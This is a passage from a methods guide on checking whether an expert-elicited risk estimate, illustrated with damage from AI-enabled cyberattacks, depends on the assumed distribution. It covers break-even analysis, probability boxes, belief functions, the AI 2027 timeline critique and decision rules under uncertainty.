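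A narrow confidence interval also does not rule out errors that respondents share. If most AI researchers misjudge how quickly companies adopt new technology, surveying more of them makes the average more precise but no more accurate. Additional answers help even less when they copy earlier ones. This is a problem for panels of simulated experts, because language models' answers probably echo published expert polls, as Kauk (2026) warns in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

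The interval also doesn't account for people who didn't respond, about 85% of those invited in 2023. Grace has some evidence that non-response didn't inflate the risk figures. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Worried volunteers therefore probably didn't produce the median, but this evidence can't show whether the researchers who answered are right.

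## Testing whether the conclusion depends on the assumed distribution

Changing the distribution family hardly moved the pooled dates in the survey of AI researchers, but it moves the running example across the regulator's threshold. An analyst can find out which kind of case they have by repeating the calculation under other assumptions:

1. Write down the conclusion, with the quantity, the threshold and the side of the threshold on which the estimate falls.
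2. Swap the distribution family while holding the expert's answers fixed.
3. Vary the weight of the tail, any caps, the dependence between inputs and the pooling rule, one at a time.
4. Run the changes in combination.
5. Find the break-even assumption, at which the conclusion flips.
6. Ask whether that assumption is plausible.

The test starts with stating the conclusion, because an analyst who skips this step can later pick whichever output did not change with the distribution. In the running example, the conclusion from the lognormal fit is "expected annual damage is above $500 million". "The risk is substantial" would be too vague to test because no result could contradict it.

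### Swapping the family

The three fits from the running example give these results:

| Result | Log-uniform | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual damage | $420 million | $525 million | Unbounded |
| Chance of more than $500 million | 25.8% | 18.8% | 17.1% |
| Chance of more than $1 billion | 15.4% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| Chance of more than $2 billion | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of more than $5 billion | 0 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
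| Chance of more than $10 billion | 0 | 0.57% | 1.07% |

The ranking reverses at $2 billion, the expert's 95th percentile. Between the median and $2 billion, the log-uniform fit gives the highest chance of exceeding any given amount, because it spreads probability evenly across orders of magnitude while the other two fits concentrate it near the median. Above $2 billion, the log-logistic fit gives the highest chance.

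No distribution family is the cautious choice for every purpose. If the regulator tolerates up to $500 million in expected damage, only the log-uniform fit passes. If the rule instead required a less than 20% chance of damage above $500 million, only the log-uniform fit would fail. If it required a less than 1% chance of damage above $10 billion, only the log-logistic fit would fail. An analyst therefore has to claim robustness separately for each output.

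### Running the combinations

Swapping whole families changes the middle of the distribution and the tail together, and in this example the two changes partly cancel out. The analyst can separate them by taking the shape below $20 million from one family and the shape above it from another. All nine combinations match the expert's three answers exactly. Expected annual damage, to the nearest $5 million, is:

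| Shape below $20 million | Log-uniform tail | Lognormal tail | Log-logistic tail, capped at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | $420 million | $600 million | $820 million |
| Lognormal | $345 million | $525 million | $745 million |
| Log-logistic | $330 million | $510 million | $730 million |

The whole-family swaps on the diagonal understate the range in both directions. In the table, the estimate is below the threshold with a log-uniform tail and above it with every other tail, regardless of the distribution used for the middle.

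Several changes can also alter the conclusion together even if none does alone. Suppose the analyst starts from the log-uniform fit, with the number of attacks uncertain as in the Monte Carlo example. Adding a correlation of 0.15 between attacks and damage raises the estimate from $420 million to about $475 million. Without that correlation, giving the lognormal a quarter of the weight in a mixture of the two families raises the estimate from $420 million to about $445 million. Both estimates are below the threshold, but making both changes raises the estimate to about $510 million, which is above it.

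When there are several experts, the test should also vary the pooling rule, since that too can move an estimate across the threshold. Five choices with three options each make 243 combinations, which a model this small can easily run.

### Finding the break-even assumption

Break-even analysis works backwards from the threshold to find how far an assumption has to move before the conclusion changes, which a list of alternative results doesn't show. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests something close to this for Bayesian networks, models that link uncertain variables by conditional probabilities. It proposes varying the network's input probabilities to see which changes matter most, and using the results to find the tolerable level of each variable.

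In the running example, each entry below is the value that brings expected annual damage to exactly $500 million:

| Assumption | Log-uniform fit | Lognormal fit | Log-logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's 95th percentile, with the median fixed and the 5th percentile adjusted to match | $25 million | $19.1 million | $11.4 million |
| Average damage within the top 5% | $40 million | $55 million | $58 million |
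| Cap on average damage per attack | Below the threshold without one | $285 million | $123 million |
| Correlation between number of attacks and damage | 0.22 | −0.04 | None is enough |

The expert put the 95th percentile at $20 million. Under the lognormal fit, an answer of $19.1 million would have reversed the conclusion, and no expert can estimate precisely enough to distinguish the two. Capping average damage at $285 million would also reverse it. The lognormal fit gives only a 0.1% chance that average damage exceeds that cap, so the finding that the risk is intolerable depends on very unlikely outcomes.

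The opposite conclusion, from the log-uniform fit, is also fragile, because it reverses when the correlation between the number of attacks and damage reaches 0.22. Under a Gaussian copula, that correlation means that if the number of attacks is above its median, there is a 57% chance that damage is above its median too. An expert could plausibly give that estimate, since a more capable AI model could increase both.

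Based on the second row of the table, the analyst can ask the expert, "If average damage turned out to be above $20 million, what would you expect it to be?" If the answer is above $58 million, the risk is above the threshold with all three shapes for the middle of the distribution, and if it is below $40 million, the risk is below the threshold with all three. For answers between those figures, whether the risk exceeds the threshold also depends on the shape of the middle. The analyst should also ask the expert to explain the answer, as with other tail questions.

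If the answer is $50 million, expected damage is close to $500 million, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it is above or below that figure. A tolerance of $300 million would have been easier to judge, because all nine combinations exceed it. But those combinations cover only the distribution shapes the analyst tried, and ruling out the rest requires a bound over all distributions that match the experts' answers.

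### Reusing finished simulation runs

Each new assumption normally needs a new simulation. When the model is slow, or a reader has the published runs but not the code, reweighting is an alternative. The analyst keeps the old runs and counts each one more or less heavily, according to how much more or less likely the new distribution makes it:

wᵢ = f_new(xᵢ) ÷ f_old(xᵢ)

new mean = Σ wᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

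Here xᵢ is the input value in run i, yᵢ is the model's result, and f_old and f_new are the old and new probability densities. To estimate the probability of exceeding a given level, the analyst divides the total weight of the runs above that level by the total weight of all runs. *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) uses the same density ratio to recalculate a failure probability for carbon dioxide storage after changing the distribution of one input. If the inputs are independent, the densities of the unchanged inputs cancel out.

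Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few runs carry most of the weight. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025), which applies the method to distributions based on expert judgement, recommends reporting the effective sample size with every reweighted result:

N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of runs when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one run has nearly all the weight. Reweighting 10,000 runs from the lognormal fit to the log-uniform gives an effective sample size of about 7,300 and recovers the correct $420 million.

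Reweighting in the other direction, from the narrower distribution to the wider one, underestimates the mean, and the effective sample size doesn't reveal the error. When 10,000 log-uniform runs are reweighted to the lognormal, the effective sample size is about 8,500, which looks even better, but the estimated mean is about $283 million instead of $525 million. The log-uniform runs contain no damage above $27.9 million, and damage above that level makes up half of the lognormal mean. Reweighting cannot add the missing runs, and the effective sample size is calculated only from the runs that exist. It is safer to simulate from the widest distribution under consideration and reweight towards the narrower ones.

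Even when the old runs include high enough damage values, few of them may fall in the range that matters. About 57 of 10,000 lognormal runs have average damage above $100 million. To match the log-logistic fit, those 57 have to be weighted to count as 107.

*Adaptive clinical trial design* also describes a coarser version for testing an expert's confidence. The analyst divides the runs at the expert's quantiles and changes the weight of each group. In the running example, if the expert's 90% interval deserves only 80% confidence, the weights of the four groups change from 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% to 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, and expected annual damage rises from $525 million to $800 million. This reweighting only makes the existing tail more likely. Refitting a lognormal to the same correction also stretches the tail, so expected annual damage rises to $1.54 billion.

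### What Sobol indices measure

Many risk models come with a "global sensitivity analysis", and it's easy to assume that this covers the choice of distribution. The usual version relies on Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the result among the inputs. For a result Y and an input Xᵢ,

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

The numerator comes from fixing Xᵢ at one value, averaging Y over all the other inputs, and measuring how much that average varies as that value changes. The total index Tᵢ adds the interactions between Xᵢ and the other inputs, and equals 1 minus the index of all the other inputs taken together. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes the standard method as assuming independent inputs.

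In the running example with an uncertain number of attacks and lognormal damage, damage alone accounts for 63% of the variance in annual damage, the number of attacks alone for 1%, and their interaction for the rest. These shares are useful for deciding what to research, but every variance in the formula comes from the lognormal curve that the analyst assumed. With the log-uniform fit, the shares are 55% for damage and 13% for attacks. With the log-logistic fit, the variance is infinite, so the shares are undefined. Damage ranks above the number of attacks under both the lognormal and log-uniform fits, and this ranking doesn't show that expected damage is on opposite sides of the threshold under the two fits.

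Variance is also a poor summary of a skewed risk. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) points out that variance carries no information about asymmetry or tails, so indices based on it are fully informative only for a Gaussian distribution.

*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) cites earlier work in which changing the input distributions changed the order of the indices. Most earlier methods for testing this needed either extra model runs or a list of alternative distributions from the user. Hart and Gremaud's method needs neither. It divides the input space into boxes, calculates which small change in the density of each box would move an index the most, and reweights the existing runs to see the effect. If two inputs swap places under such a change, the user can't be sure which matters more.

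The method needs inputs with a minimum and a maximum, so damage with no upper limit would need a cap first. It also searches only near the original distribution. In one example, a model of atmospheric convection, the indices at first looked robust only because the boxes were too coarse to allow more than tiny changes. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) instead has the user assign probabilities to several candidate distributions, which can also share a single set of model runs. Both approaches test how stable the model's ranking of its inputs is. Swapping the distribution family tests more directly whether the result stays above a threshold.

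### Specification curves

When there are many combinations of analysis choices, a specification curve shows all their results in one chart. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes the method, which comes from research on how analysts' choices affect published findings. The analyst lists the reasonable choices, calculates the result for every combination, and plots the results from lowest to highest. A grid below the curve shows which choices produced each point.

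For the nine combinations above, the curve would rise from $330 million to $820 million and cross the threshold after the third point. The grid would show that all three points below the threshold use a log-uniform tail, while the three shapes for the middle are scattered along the curve. Readers could therefore see that the choice of tail is the one to debate.

The chart gets harder to read as it grows. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) uses six charts to show 960 combinations. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) keeps the grid small by marking only the three choices that most often invalidated a result.

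Six of the nine combinations are above the threshold, but this doesn't mean there is a 67% chance that the risk is intolerable. If the analyst added three more combinations with a short tail, the share would fall to half without any new evidence about cyberattacks. According to *IPMAN* (2026), researchers tend to agree that such an analysis should show which choices matter rather than the spread of estimates, yet the usual ways of reporting it don't support that reading. For a risk estimate, it helps to draw the threshold on the chart and explain why each choice is defensible, including the cap built into a log-uniform tail.

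### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 a forecasting group published AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, along with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The model's main input was the time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that AI systems complete with 80% reliability. The forecasters gave ranges for how long the horizon takes to double, and the simulation drew doubling times from lognormal distributions.

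One critic argued that a lognormal is the wrong family for doubling times and greatly inflates the chance of very fast progress. The critic preferred an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance, which describes how long a quantity that drifts upwards with random fluctuations takes to reach a given level, such as twice its starting size. One of the model's authors asked in reply how much the choice mattered, and said the two curves looked very similar when plotted. The critic then narrowed the claim to one of the two doubling-time inputs, whose 10th and 90th percentiles were half a month and 18 months.

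The claim is easy to check for that input:

| Chance that the horizon doubles in less than | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian, same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 months | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 months | 10% | 12% |
| 1 month | 22% | 29% |
| 3 months | 50% | 59% |

The critic is right about doubling times of a few days, which are up to 20 times more likely under the lognormal than under the inverse Gaussian. But the curves cross at about 11 days, and above that fast progress is more likely under the inverse Gaussian. Its median is 2.1 months, against 3 months for the lognormal. Switching to the inverse Gaussian on these terms would therefore be unlikely to make the forecast much slower. As the author said, the two distributions are nearly identical for the other input, which ran from 2.5 to 9 months.

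The critic's better point was about the spread. The doubling time ranges from half a month to 18 months, and that uncertainty is much of the reason the model produces early dates. The critic noted that an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and less spread would give later dates. But reducing the spread challenges the forecasters' answers, whereas a test of the distribution family has to hold those answers fixed. Measuring how much either change matters would require running the whole model with each version and comparing the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

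A wider critique dealt with the shape of the trend. In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, said little about the lognormal sampling, without endorsing it, and concentrated on the "superexponential" curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the probability. On this curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T₀, the time for infinitely many doublings is a geometric series:

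T₀ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T₀ ÷ 0.1

If the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months (T₀) and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The model treated the 10% as certain. titotal then fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the same historical data. The fits were almost equally good, but by 2030 one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

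titotal also found a sensitivity test that could not have failed. The forecasters had estimated when AI systems would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, by fitting a curve with an assumed maximum score of 2. They reported that changing the maximum hardly mattered, having tried 1.75 and 2.25. Both are above 1.5. With a maximum of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target. The forecasters defended their range on the grounds that scores well above 1 were probably achievable, which may be true, but it is an argument about the break-even value and the test itself had never gone near it.

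The authors accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, with a chance above 10% even without the superexponential trend.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, and the group attributes more of the shift to changes in the model than to new evidence. The largest change, which added about two years, was a lower estimate of how much AI systems speed up research before they can fully automate coding. The result still depends heavily on the shape of the trend. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, replacing the superexponential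 trend with an exponential one delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If the exponential trend instead uses the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the date is 2030. Readers can change the trend and the other parameters on the group's website to look for the break-even values themselves.

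## Bounding the result when no distribution can be justified

Expected annual damage ranges from $330 million to $820 million across the nine combinations of middle and tail, but countless other curves match the same three answers. The analyst can find the most extreme results without trying every curve, because the answers fix how much probability lies in each of four ranges. The extremes come from moving all the probability in each range to one end of that range.

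### The arithmetic

| Range for average damage ($m) | Probability | Contribution to the mean, all at the low end ($m) | Contribution to the mean, all at the high end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 5% | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 to 1 | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.45 |
| 1 to 20 | 45% | 0.45 | 9 |
| 20 to M | 5% | 1 | 0.05 × M |
| Total | 100% | 1.47 | 9.45 + 0.05 × M |

The mean is at least $1.47 million per attack, or $147 million a year. It has no upper limit, because nothing the expert said limits M, the largest possible average damage per attack. If M is at most $1 billion, the mean is at most $59.5 million per attack, or about $5.9 billion a year.

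The same method bounds exceedance probabilities. Annual damage exceeds $500 million when average damage exceeds $5 million. The top 5% of the probability always lies above $5 million, and the 45% between $1 million and $20 million could lie entirely above or entirely below it, so the chance is between 5% and 50%. Only the top 5% can contribute to the chance of annual damage above $10 billion, so that chance is between 0 and 5%. The lognormal fit gave 18.8% for the $500 million threshold and 0.57% for the $10 billion threshold.

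The bounds don't establish that the risk exceeds a tolerance of $300 million, even though all nine combinations exceeded it. Every matching distribution exceeds the tolerance only if the tolerance is below $147 million. Adding a cap also can't establish that the risk is below a tolerance of $500 million. Even if no value above $20 million were possible, the mean could be as high as $10.5 million, which amounts to over $1 billion a year, because the 45% block might sit near the top of its range.

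### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, collects these bounds for every level of damage at once. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, define it as a pair of cumulative curves that enclose an imprecisely known distribution. In the running example both curves are staircases. They touch at each of the expert's three answers and are far apart in between:

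| Annual damage above | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 50% | 95% | 65% |
| $500 million | 5% | 50% | 19% |
| $5 billion | 0 | 5% | 1.6% |

To carry boxes through a model, the analyst works with the blocks. Suppose the number of attacks is uncertain again, with a 5th percentile of 27, a median of 80 and a 95th percentile of 240. Suppose also that there can't be more than 1,000 attacks, or more than $1,000 million of average damage. If the two inputs are independent, the steps are:

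1. Pair each of the four ranges for attacks with each of the four ranges for damage.
2. Multiply the two low ends and the two high ends to get a range for annual damage.
3. Multiply the two probabilities.
4. For the lowest chance of exceeding a level, add up the pairs whose low end is above it. For the highest chance, add up the pairs whose high end is above it.

For example, 80 to 240 attacks a year at $1 million to $20 million each would cause annual damage of between $80 million and $4.8 billion. The probability of this pair of ranges is 45% × 45%, or about 20%. Because the damage could fall on either side of $500 million, that 20% counts towards the highest chance of exceeding $500 million but not the lowest.

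For a sum, the analyst adds the ends of the slices instead of multiplying them. Ferson and colleagues show this with two inputs cut into 100 slices each, which gives 10,000 sums, each with a probability of 0.0001. They warn that the version assuming independence can fail when a quantity appears twice in a formula, because it treats the quantity as independent of itself. Rewriting "attacks × ransom + attacks × downtime" as "attacks × (ransom + downtime)" avoids this problem.

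If the dependence is unknown, the third step is no longer valid, and the analyst looks for the ways of matching the blocks that give the lowest and highest probabilities, much as with the Fréchet bounds for two events. The lowest chance of exceeding $500 million falls to zero, because the 5% of cases with the costliest attacks could be the 5% with almost no attacks. The highest comes from matching the largest numbers of attacks with low damage per attack, because the low-damage cases would not otherwise exceed $500 million.

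| Relation between attacks and damage | Chance of more than $500 million | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.8% to 52% | $89 million to $11.6 billion |
| Unknown | 0 to 55% | $14 million to $52 billion |

Not knowing the dependence hardly changes the range for the chance of exceeding $500 million, which was already wide, but it makes the range for the mean far wider. If the result were a sum, the dependence wouldn't affect the mean, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

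Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) point out in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that dependence between two inputs usually doesn't affect the result when one of them is known only as an interval. If the analyst knows only that there will be between 27 and 240 attacks, and damage follows the lognormal fit, the chance of exceeding $500 million is between 5% and 34% however the two are related. These bounds already allow for any number of attacks in the interval at every level of damage, so no correlation can widen them.

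### Which extra facts narrow the bounds

Further facts about average damage per attack narrow different outputs. These rows go back to 100 attacks:

| Known in addition to the three answers | Mean damage per attack ($m) | Chance of more than $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 to unlimited | 5% to 50% |
| Cap of $1,000 million | 1.5 to 59.5 | 5% to 50% |
| Cap of $100 million | 1.5 to 14.5 | 5% to 50% |
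| Cap of $1,000 million, quartiles of $0.29 million and $3.4 million | 2.0 to 55.2 | 5% to 25% |
| Cap of $1,000 million, one mode | 2.8 to 30.5 | 5% to 41% |
| Average of $60 million within the top 5% | 3.5 to 12.5 | 5% to 50% |

A physical cap lowers the upper bound on the mean the most, if someone can defend a low cap. Ferson and colleagues caution that the possible range is usually wider than the probable or observed range, so the largest loss on record is a poor choice of cap. In their example with 15 measurements, the upper bound on the mean rises linearly with the assumed maximum.

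The quartiles hardly affect the highest possible mean, which depends on the top 5%, but they halve the highest possible chance of exceeding $500 million. If the regulator cares about that chance, the analyst can do better still by asking the expert for it directly.

"One mode" means that the density rises to a single peak and then falls. The three answers put 5% of the probability in the first $0.05 million and only 45% in the next $0.95 million, so a single peak must lie below $1 million, and the density can't rise again above it. The 45% between $1 million and $20 million therefore has its highest possible average when it is spread evenly, which is $10.5 million instead of the $20 million possible without this assumption. The top 5% can also, at most, be spread evenly over its range. Most experts would probably accept a single peak, but the bounds depend on whether the peak is assumed in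 dollars or in their logarithms.

Break-even analysis suggested asking the expert for the average within the top 5%. With three candidate shapes for the middle, an answer above $58 million was enough to put the risk over the threshold. With no shape assumed, the answer must be above about $91 million. No answer is low enough by itself to put the risk below the threshold, because the middle alone can push the mean past $5 million. If the expert also accepts that the distribution has a single peak and gives the quartiles in the table, an answer below about $38 million is enough to put the risk below the threshold. In a larger model, the analyst could repeat this exercise for each input. *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) considers sensitivity analysis for models of this kind.

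### A known mean: Markov and Cantelli

If the expert states a mean, the regulator's question about expected harm is answered, and the mean also limits the chance of a catastrophe. For a quantity X that can't be negative, with mean μ, Markov's inequality is

P(X ≥ a) ≤ μ ÷ a

It holds because outcomes of at least a contribute at least a × P(X ≥ a) to the mean, and the other outcomes contribute nothing negative. Cantelli's inequality also uses the standard deviation s:

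P(X ≥ μ + t) ≤ s² ÷ (s² + t²), for any t above zero

If we treat the lognormal fit's mean of $5.3 million and standard deviation of $27 million as facts but don't assume the shape, Markov's inequality limits the chance that average damage reaches $100 million to 5.3%, and Cantelli's limits it to 7.5%. Both limits are weaker than the 5% that follows from the expert's 95th percentile. At $1,000 million they fall to 0.53% and 0.07%, so both inequalities help with very extreme outcomes, especially Cantelli's. The lognormal fit itself gives 0.007% there.

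Combining the mean with the three answers gives a tighter limit than using either alone. Suppose the expert gives a mean of $5 million. The answers account for at least $1.47 million of it, which leaves at most $3.53 million to raise part of the top 5% from $20 million to $100 million. The probability of reaching $100 million is therefore at most 3.53 ÷ 80, or 4.4%. For $1,000 million, the limit is 3.53 ÷ 980, or 0.36%.

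Cantelli's inequality needs a standard deviation, which few experts could give for such a skewed quantity. An analyst who takes it from a fitted curve is again relying on an assumed tail. Markov's inequality, which uses the mean instead, is safer, but the expert's estimate of the mean also depends on a judgement about the tail.

### Sets, beliefs and possibilities

A p-box is one of several ways to describe uncertainty without committing to a single distribution. The most general is imprecise probability, in which the analyst keeps a set of distributions and reports the lowest and highest probabilities they give. If the set contains the log-uniform, lognormal and log-logistic fits, the chance of annual damage above $500 million is between 17.1% and 25.8%. This range is far narrower than the p-box's 5% to 50% only because the analyst left out all other distribution shapes.

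Analysts can also update such a set with data, one distribution at a time. Ferson and colleagues start with normal distributions whose means lie between −1 and 1, and combine them with evidence that points to a value between 14 and 16. The updated means run from 2.7 to 10. Every updated distribution is narrower than the original, even though the evidence was a complete surprise. Ferson and colleagues find this troublesome because a surprise ought to leave people less certain.

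Dempster–Shafer theory, or evidence theory, assigns probability to ranges or groups of outcomes without dividing it among the outcomes inside them. The *belief* in a claim is the total probability of the ranges that lie wholly inside it. The *plausibility* is the total for all ranges that overlap it. The four blocks of the running example already have this form. For annual damage above $500 million, belief is 5% and plausibility is 50%, the same figures as the p-box. Ferson and colleagues show that each representation can be converted into the other, although converting to a p-box can lose detail.

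Possibility theory grades each value from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely possible), and the possibility of a claim is the highest grade among the values that would make it true. The claim's *necessity* is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite claim. Suppose an expert is 50% sure that average damage lies between $0.29 million and $3.4 million, and 90% sure that it lies between $0.05 million and $20 million. Values in the inner interval get a grade of 1, those between the two intervals 0.5, and those outside both 0.1. The claim that average damage exceeds $100 million then has a possibility of 0.1 and a necessity of 0. The upper figure, 0.1, is twice the p-box's 5%, because a confidence interval doesn't show how the remaining 10% is split between its two ends. Possibility theory therefore suits the four-step question, which also leaves that split open.

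### The case against a single P(doom)

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends belief and plausibility for the most speculative AI risks. Experts are often asked for their "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Lohn argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance dominates for the most speculative risks.

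Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four faces could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone who estimated the probability from only the faces they had seen would get 1/3.

Policymakers should keep asking experts for probabilities, but they should also ask how certain each expert is that the catastrophe will occur (C) and how certain that it won't (N). The remainder, I = 1 − C − N, represents the expert's ignorance. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I.

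Lohn applies this to a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25% and a "skeptical" group put it at 0.1%. If probability is C ÷ (C + N), many triplets fit each figure. The concerned group's triplet could be [0.25, 0.75, 0], with a plausibility of 25%, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with a plausibility of 99.7%. The two groups could also share a belief of 0.0005, with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the skeptics. They would then agree on the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and how much anyone knows. Nobody asked the two groups the extra questions, so these triplets are only examples of what they could have answered.

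The formula for turning a triplet into a probability rests on an assumption, because it divides the ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this gives 25%, while splitting the ignorance evenly gives about 50%. An analyst who needs a single probability still has to choose how to divide the ignorance.

Combining experts' estimates also requires choosing a rule. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. If both assign the rest of their confidence to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and contradict each other with weight 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what is left, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric averaging, is for experts judging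 the same evidence.

| What the rest of their confidence means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
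| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The belief values in the table vary tenfold. Much of that variation comes from uncertainty about what the experts meant, which the two extra questions would clear up, but the analyst would still have to choose a combination rule. Dempster's and Yager's rules assume independent evidence, and AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so logarithmic pooling looks like the better default.

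Lohn concedes that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. In a well-known example from Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis and 1% sure of a brain tumour, while another is 99% sure of concussion and 1% sure of a tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

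Lohn also concedes that belief and plausibility are no easier to elicit than probabilities, and could be less accurate because analysts have more practice with probabilities. When experts disagree, the two figures aren't always bounds on a probability. Lohn mainly claims that belief and plausibility help people think and communicate more clearly, and accepts that ordinary probability may be the best tool. Lohn also says that probabilistic techniques are often appropriate for cyber intrusions, which are common enough to produce statistics.

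Plausibility is also difficult to use as a guide to policy because it is high whenever there is little evidence against a claim. Lohn suggests that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate stronger action, but many badly understood dangers would score close to 1. Plausibility can't rank them, and a policymaker who reacted to it alone would have to treat them all as urgent.

### Is a wide range an answer?

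An obvious objection to all these methods is that their results are too wide to use. A regulator who hears that expected damage is at least $147 million a year, with no upper limit, has learned very little. The bounds also come from distributions that nobody believes. The highest mean, for example, requires the expert to believe there is a 45% chance that average damage is exactly $20 million. The expert surely knows more than they can express in three numbers, and a smooth curve is a reasonable guess at the rest.

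Defenders reply that the width of the bounds is itself a finding. If the expert's three answers are the only evidence, any narrower result depends on added assumptions, and comparing it with the bounds shows how much those assumptions narrowed it. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, notes that Monte Carlo simulations usually need either considerable data or several assumptions in its place. If the expert knows more, the analyst can ask for that information and narrow the bounds openly.

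A common compromise is to average over several models. Jackson and colleagues favour comparing or averaging several models with different structures. They cite weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging has produced well-calibrated forecasts by weighting each model by how well it predicts. They also value disagreement between models, because it shows which assumptions matter most.

Weather forecasters can check their models against the weather every day and adjust the weights, but an analyst can't do this with distribution families. The three fits in the running example all pass exactly through the expert's answers, so those answers give no reason to prefer one, and the final weights are the ones the analyst started with. Equal weights on the log-uniform and lognormal fits give an average of $473 million a year, which is below the $500 million threshold. This average exceeds the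 threshold once the lognormal has more than about 76% of the weight. Any weight on the uncapped log-logistic makes the average infinite. With the log-logistic capped at $1 billion, equal weights on all three fits give $559 million.

Averaging across distribution families is still reasonable when someone has to commit to one figure, as an insurer does when setting a premium. It is better than treating one family as correct, provided the analyst publishes the weights and the break-even weight. For a regulator, the bounds are more useful as a first step than as a final result, because they quickly show whether the distribution's shape can matter and which question to ask next. A few extra facts often narrow the bounds a great deal.

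### Choosing an action with only bounds

A decision doesn't always require a single distribution. Suppose the regulator can allow an AI system's release, require safeguards that cost $200 million and halve the damage, or block the release at a cost of $900 million in lost benefits. With average damage capped at $100 million per attack, expected annual damage from an unrestricted release lies between $147 million and $1,445 million.

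| Option | Lowest cost ($m) | Highest cost ($m) | Largest regret ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 147 | 1,445 | 545 |
| Require safeguards | 274 | 923 | 126 |
| Block | 900 | 900 | 753 |

The worst-case rule picks the option whose highest possible cost is lowest, which is blocking the release. An optimist who compares the lowest possible costs would allow it. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option at the same level of damage. If damage is $147 million, blocking costs $753 million more than allowing the release. Minimising the largest regret leads to safeguards, because their cost is never far above that of the best option.

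A fourth rule takes a weighted average of each option's highest and lowest costs. Safeguards are the best option if the highest cost gets a weight between about 20% and 96%, so the regulator doesn't have to settle on an exact weight. The most cautious rule rejects an option only if another beats it under every distribution. Here it rejects nothing, which reflects the uncertainty but leaves the regulator without a decision.

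The cap affects these rules too. With a cap below about $91 million, the worst-case rule switches from blocking to safeguards. With a cap above about $390 million, minimising regret switches from safeguards to blocking. With no cap, both rules favour blocking, however unlikely the extreme damage is. A regulator who uses either rule therefore needs good evidence for the cap.

A fixed threshold also needs a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. If the developer has to show that expected damage is below $500 million under every distribution, the three answers aren't enough, whatever cap is used. They also aren't enough if the regulator has to show that expected damage is above $500 million under every distribution.

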